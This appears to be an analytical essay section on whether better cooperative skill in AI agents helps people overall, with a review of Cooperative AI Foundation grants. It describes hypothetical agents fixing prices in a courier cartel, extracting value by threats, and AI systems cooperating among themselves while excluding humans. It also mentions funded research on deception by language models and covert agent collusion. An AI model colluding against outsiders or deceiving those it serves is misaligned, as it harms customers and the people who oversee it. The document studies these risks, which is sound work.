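If funders can't separate the good uses of cooperative skill from the bad, they could still support it on the grounds that the good uses outweigh the bad. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and widely shared increases in *cooperative competence* tend to make people better off overall, and gave three arguments for this. The hypothesis could be false, because competence here means skill at helping the agents who cooperate, whatever happens to others.

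One argument is that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while any harm to outsiders is a side effect. If enough people become better at cooperating, the total benefits will often exceed the total harm. But the harm can also exceed the benefits, as with the parcel cartel, which gains £400 a day while its customers lose more.

The argument is stronger when the skill is widely shared. If the customers' agents also learn to cooperate, they could offer all 100 daily parcels to one courier for a year at £7 each. Delivery costs £4 per parcel, so the winner would make £300 a day instead of the £200 it makes in the cartel. Each firm would then have a reason to leave the cartel, and its rival couldn't retaliate by undercutting it until the year was over. Better cooperation among customers could therefore undo the harm from better cooperation among firms, though it wouldn't help anybody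 without an agent.

Another argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out while gains in cooperative skill add up. Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, each have an agent, and new training lets an agent find deals worth 2 to each firm and also extract 3 from an untrained rival by threats. If both agents have the training, the threats cancel out and each firm gains 2. If only Ash's agent has it, Ash gains 5 and Birch loses 1. Even with equal skills, both firms can end up worse off than before if each has to spend 3 on protecting itself from the other.

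Dafoe and colleagues say the argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, pointing out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive because the leaders who have them became more cautious. That record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of eighty years without one.

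Two campaigns with the same persuasive AI might offset each other, but a campaign and an ordinary voter are not equally matched. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the best systems may go to those with the most money. They add that even with equal access, the companies that build the systems could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

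The last argument is that cells joined to form animals, tribes grew into cities and states, and large cooperative groups seem to have outdone small parasitic or hostile ones. However, a group can win without making its members better off. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe himself says that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Societies became much larger and more organised over that period, so the historical record does not clearly support the hypothesis.

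In the same interview, Dafoe said the hypothesis was "probably true" but worth questioning. He compared cooperation to trade. Two people who start trading may stop doing business with somebody else, but he thinks trade eventually benefits almost everyone, because each person looks for the best role available. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that human cooperation had also produced factory farming, and that the suffering of pigs and cows, which cannot negotiate for a better role, might outweigh the gains to people.

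Dafoe accepted this as an example of exclusion and said it might be a warning for humans. If AI systems can cooperate much better with one another than with us, they may leave us out of trade and decisions. The comparison with trade is not very reassuring here, because it assumes that everyone still has something others want. The hypothesis is most plausible where the people affected have capable agents of their own, or laws that protect them from other people's deals, and least plausible where one group gains the skill long before the others.

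### What the foundation funded

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants are some evidence of whether the aim of differential progress changed what researchers studied. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists 12 grants that started between 2021 and 2024. Two of the earliest, which began before Clifton and Martin's seminar, went to university groups with broad programmes. One of them was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.

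Some later grants funded work that could have coercive uses. One paid £10,000 for research on *opponent shaping*, in which an agent acts to steer what others learn. Another paid $140,000 for work on leaders that commit to a strategy before others act. Both projects aimed at better results for everyone, but an agent could also use opponent shaping to exploit others, and a leader's commitment is one-sided, a kind that Dafoe and colleagues thought less favourable to cooperation. A grant of $450,000 funded research on negotiation and deception by language models, partly to help defend against deceptive ones.

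According to *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation deliberately made its 2024 call for proposals as inclusive as possible, while its 2025 call listed specific areas. In the area of cooperation-relevant capabilities, the foundation says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and measures that distinguish desirable from undesirable uses. It also invites research on how far differential development is possible, so it treats its own strategy as partly unproven.

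Two awards listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) closely fit this aim. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) to measure the capabilities that AI systems could use for coercion, some of which also help cooperation. Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk received £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite. Most of the earlier grants were much larger.

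By 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, set up with Google DeepMind and other partners, offers grants of up to $1 million for understanding and controlling the risks from large numbers of interacting agents. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) lists 14 fellows, one of whom plans to study how agents coordinate covertly, and another to build decoy agents that test for collusion.

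Differential progress clearly influenced what the foundation asked for, and it probably led to a few grants, such as the one on coercion. Its wider influence is harder to judge because the foundation's lists don't include rejected proposals, which would show what the policy kept out. Companies also began to deploy language-model agents widely in these years, which gave funders a separate reason to worry about collusion and conflict.

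The foundation also asks whether work is "likely to be done anyway". Work on negotiation and persuasion probably will be, because firms want agents that get good deals. The AI systems that beat the debaters were general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, instructed to persuade by providing information. A small charity that funds more work on these skills will probably not speed up their development much or add much danger.

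The foundation's 2026 fund likewise expects market forces to deal with some of the problems and aims to fill the gaps. Protecting outsiders is a likely gap. A courier firm might pay for a system that makes its agent's promises credible, since that would win it better deals. It has much less reason to pay for a test that could catch its agent fixing prices with Birch's agent, although a competition authority might pay for one.
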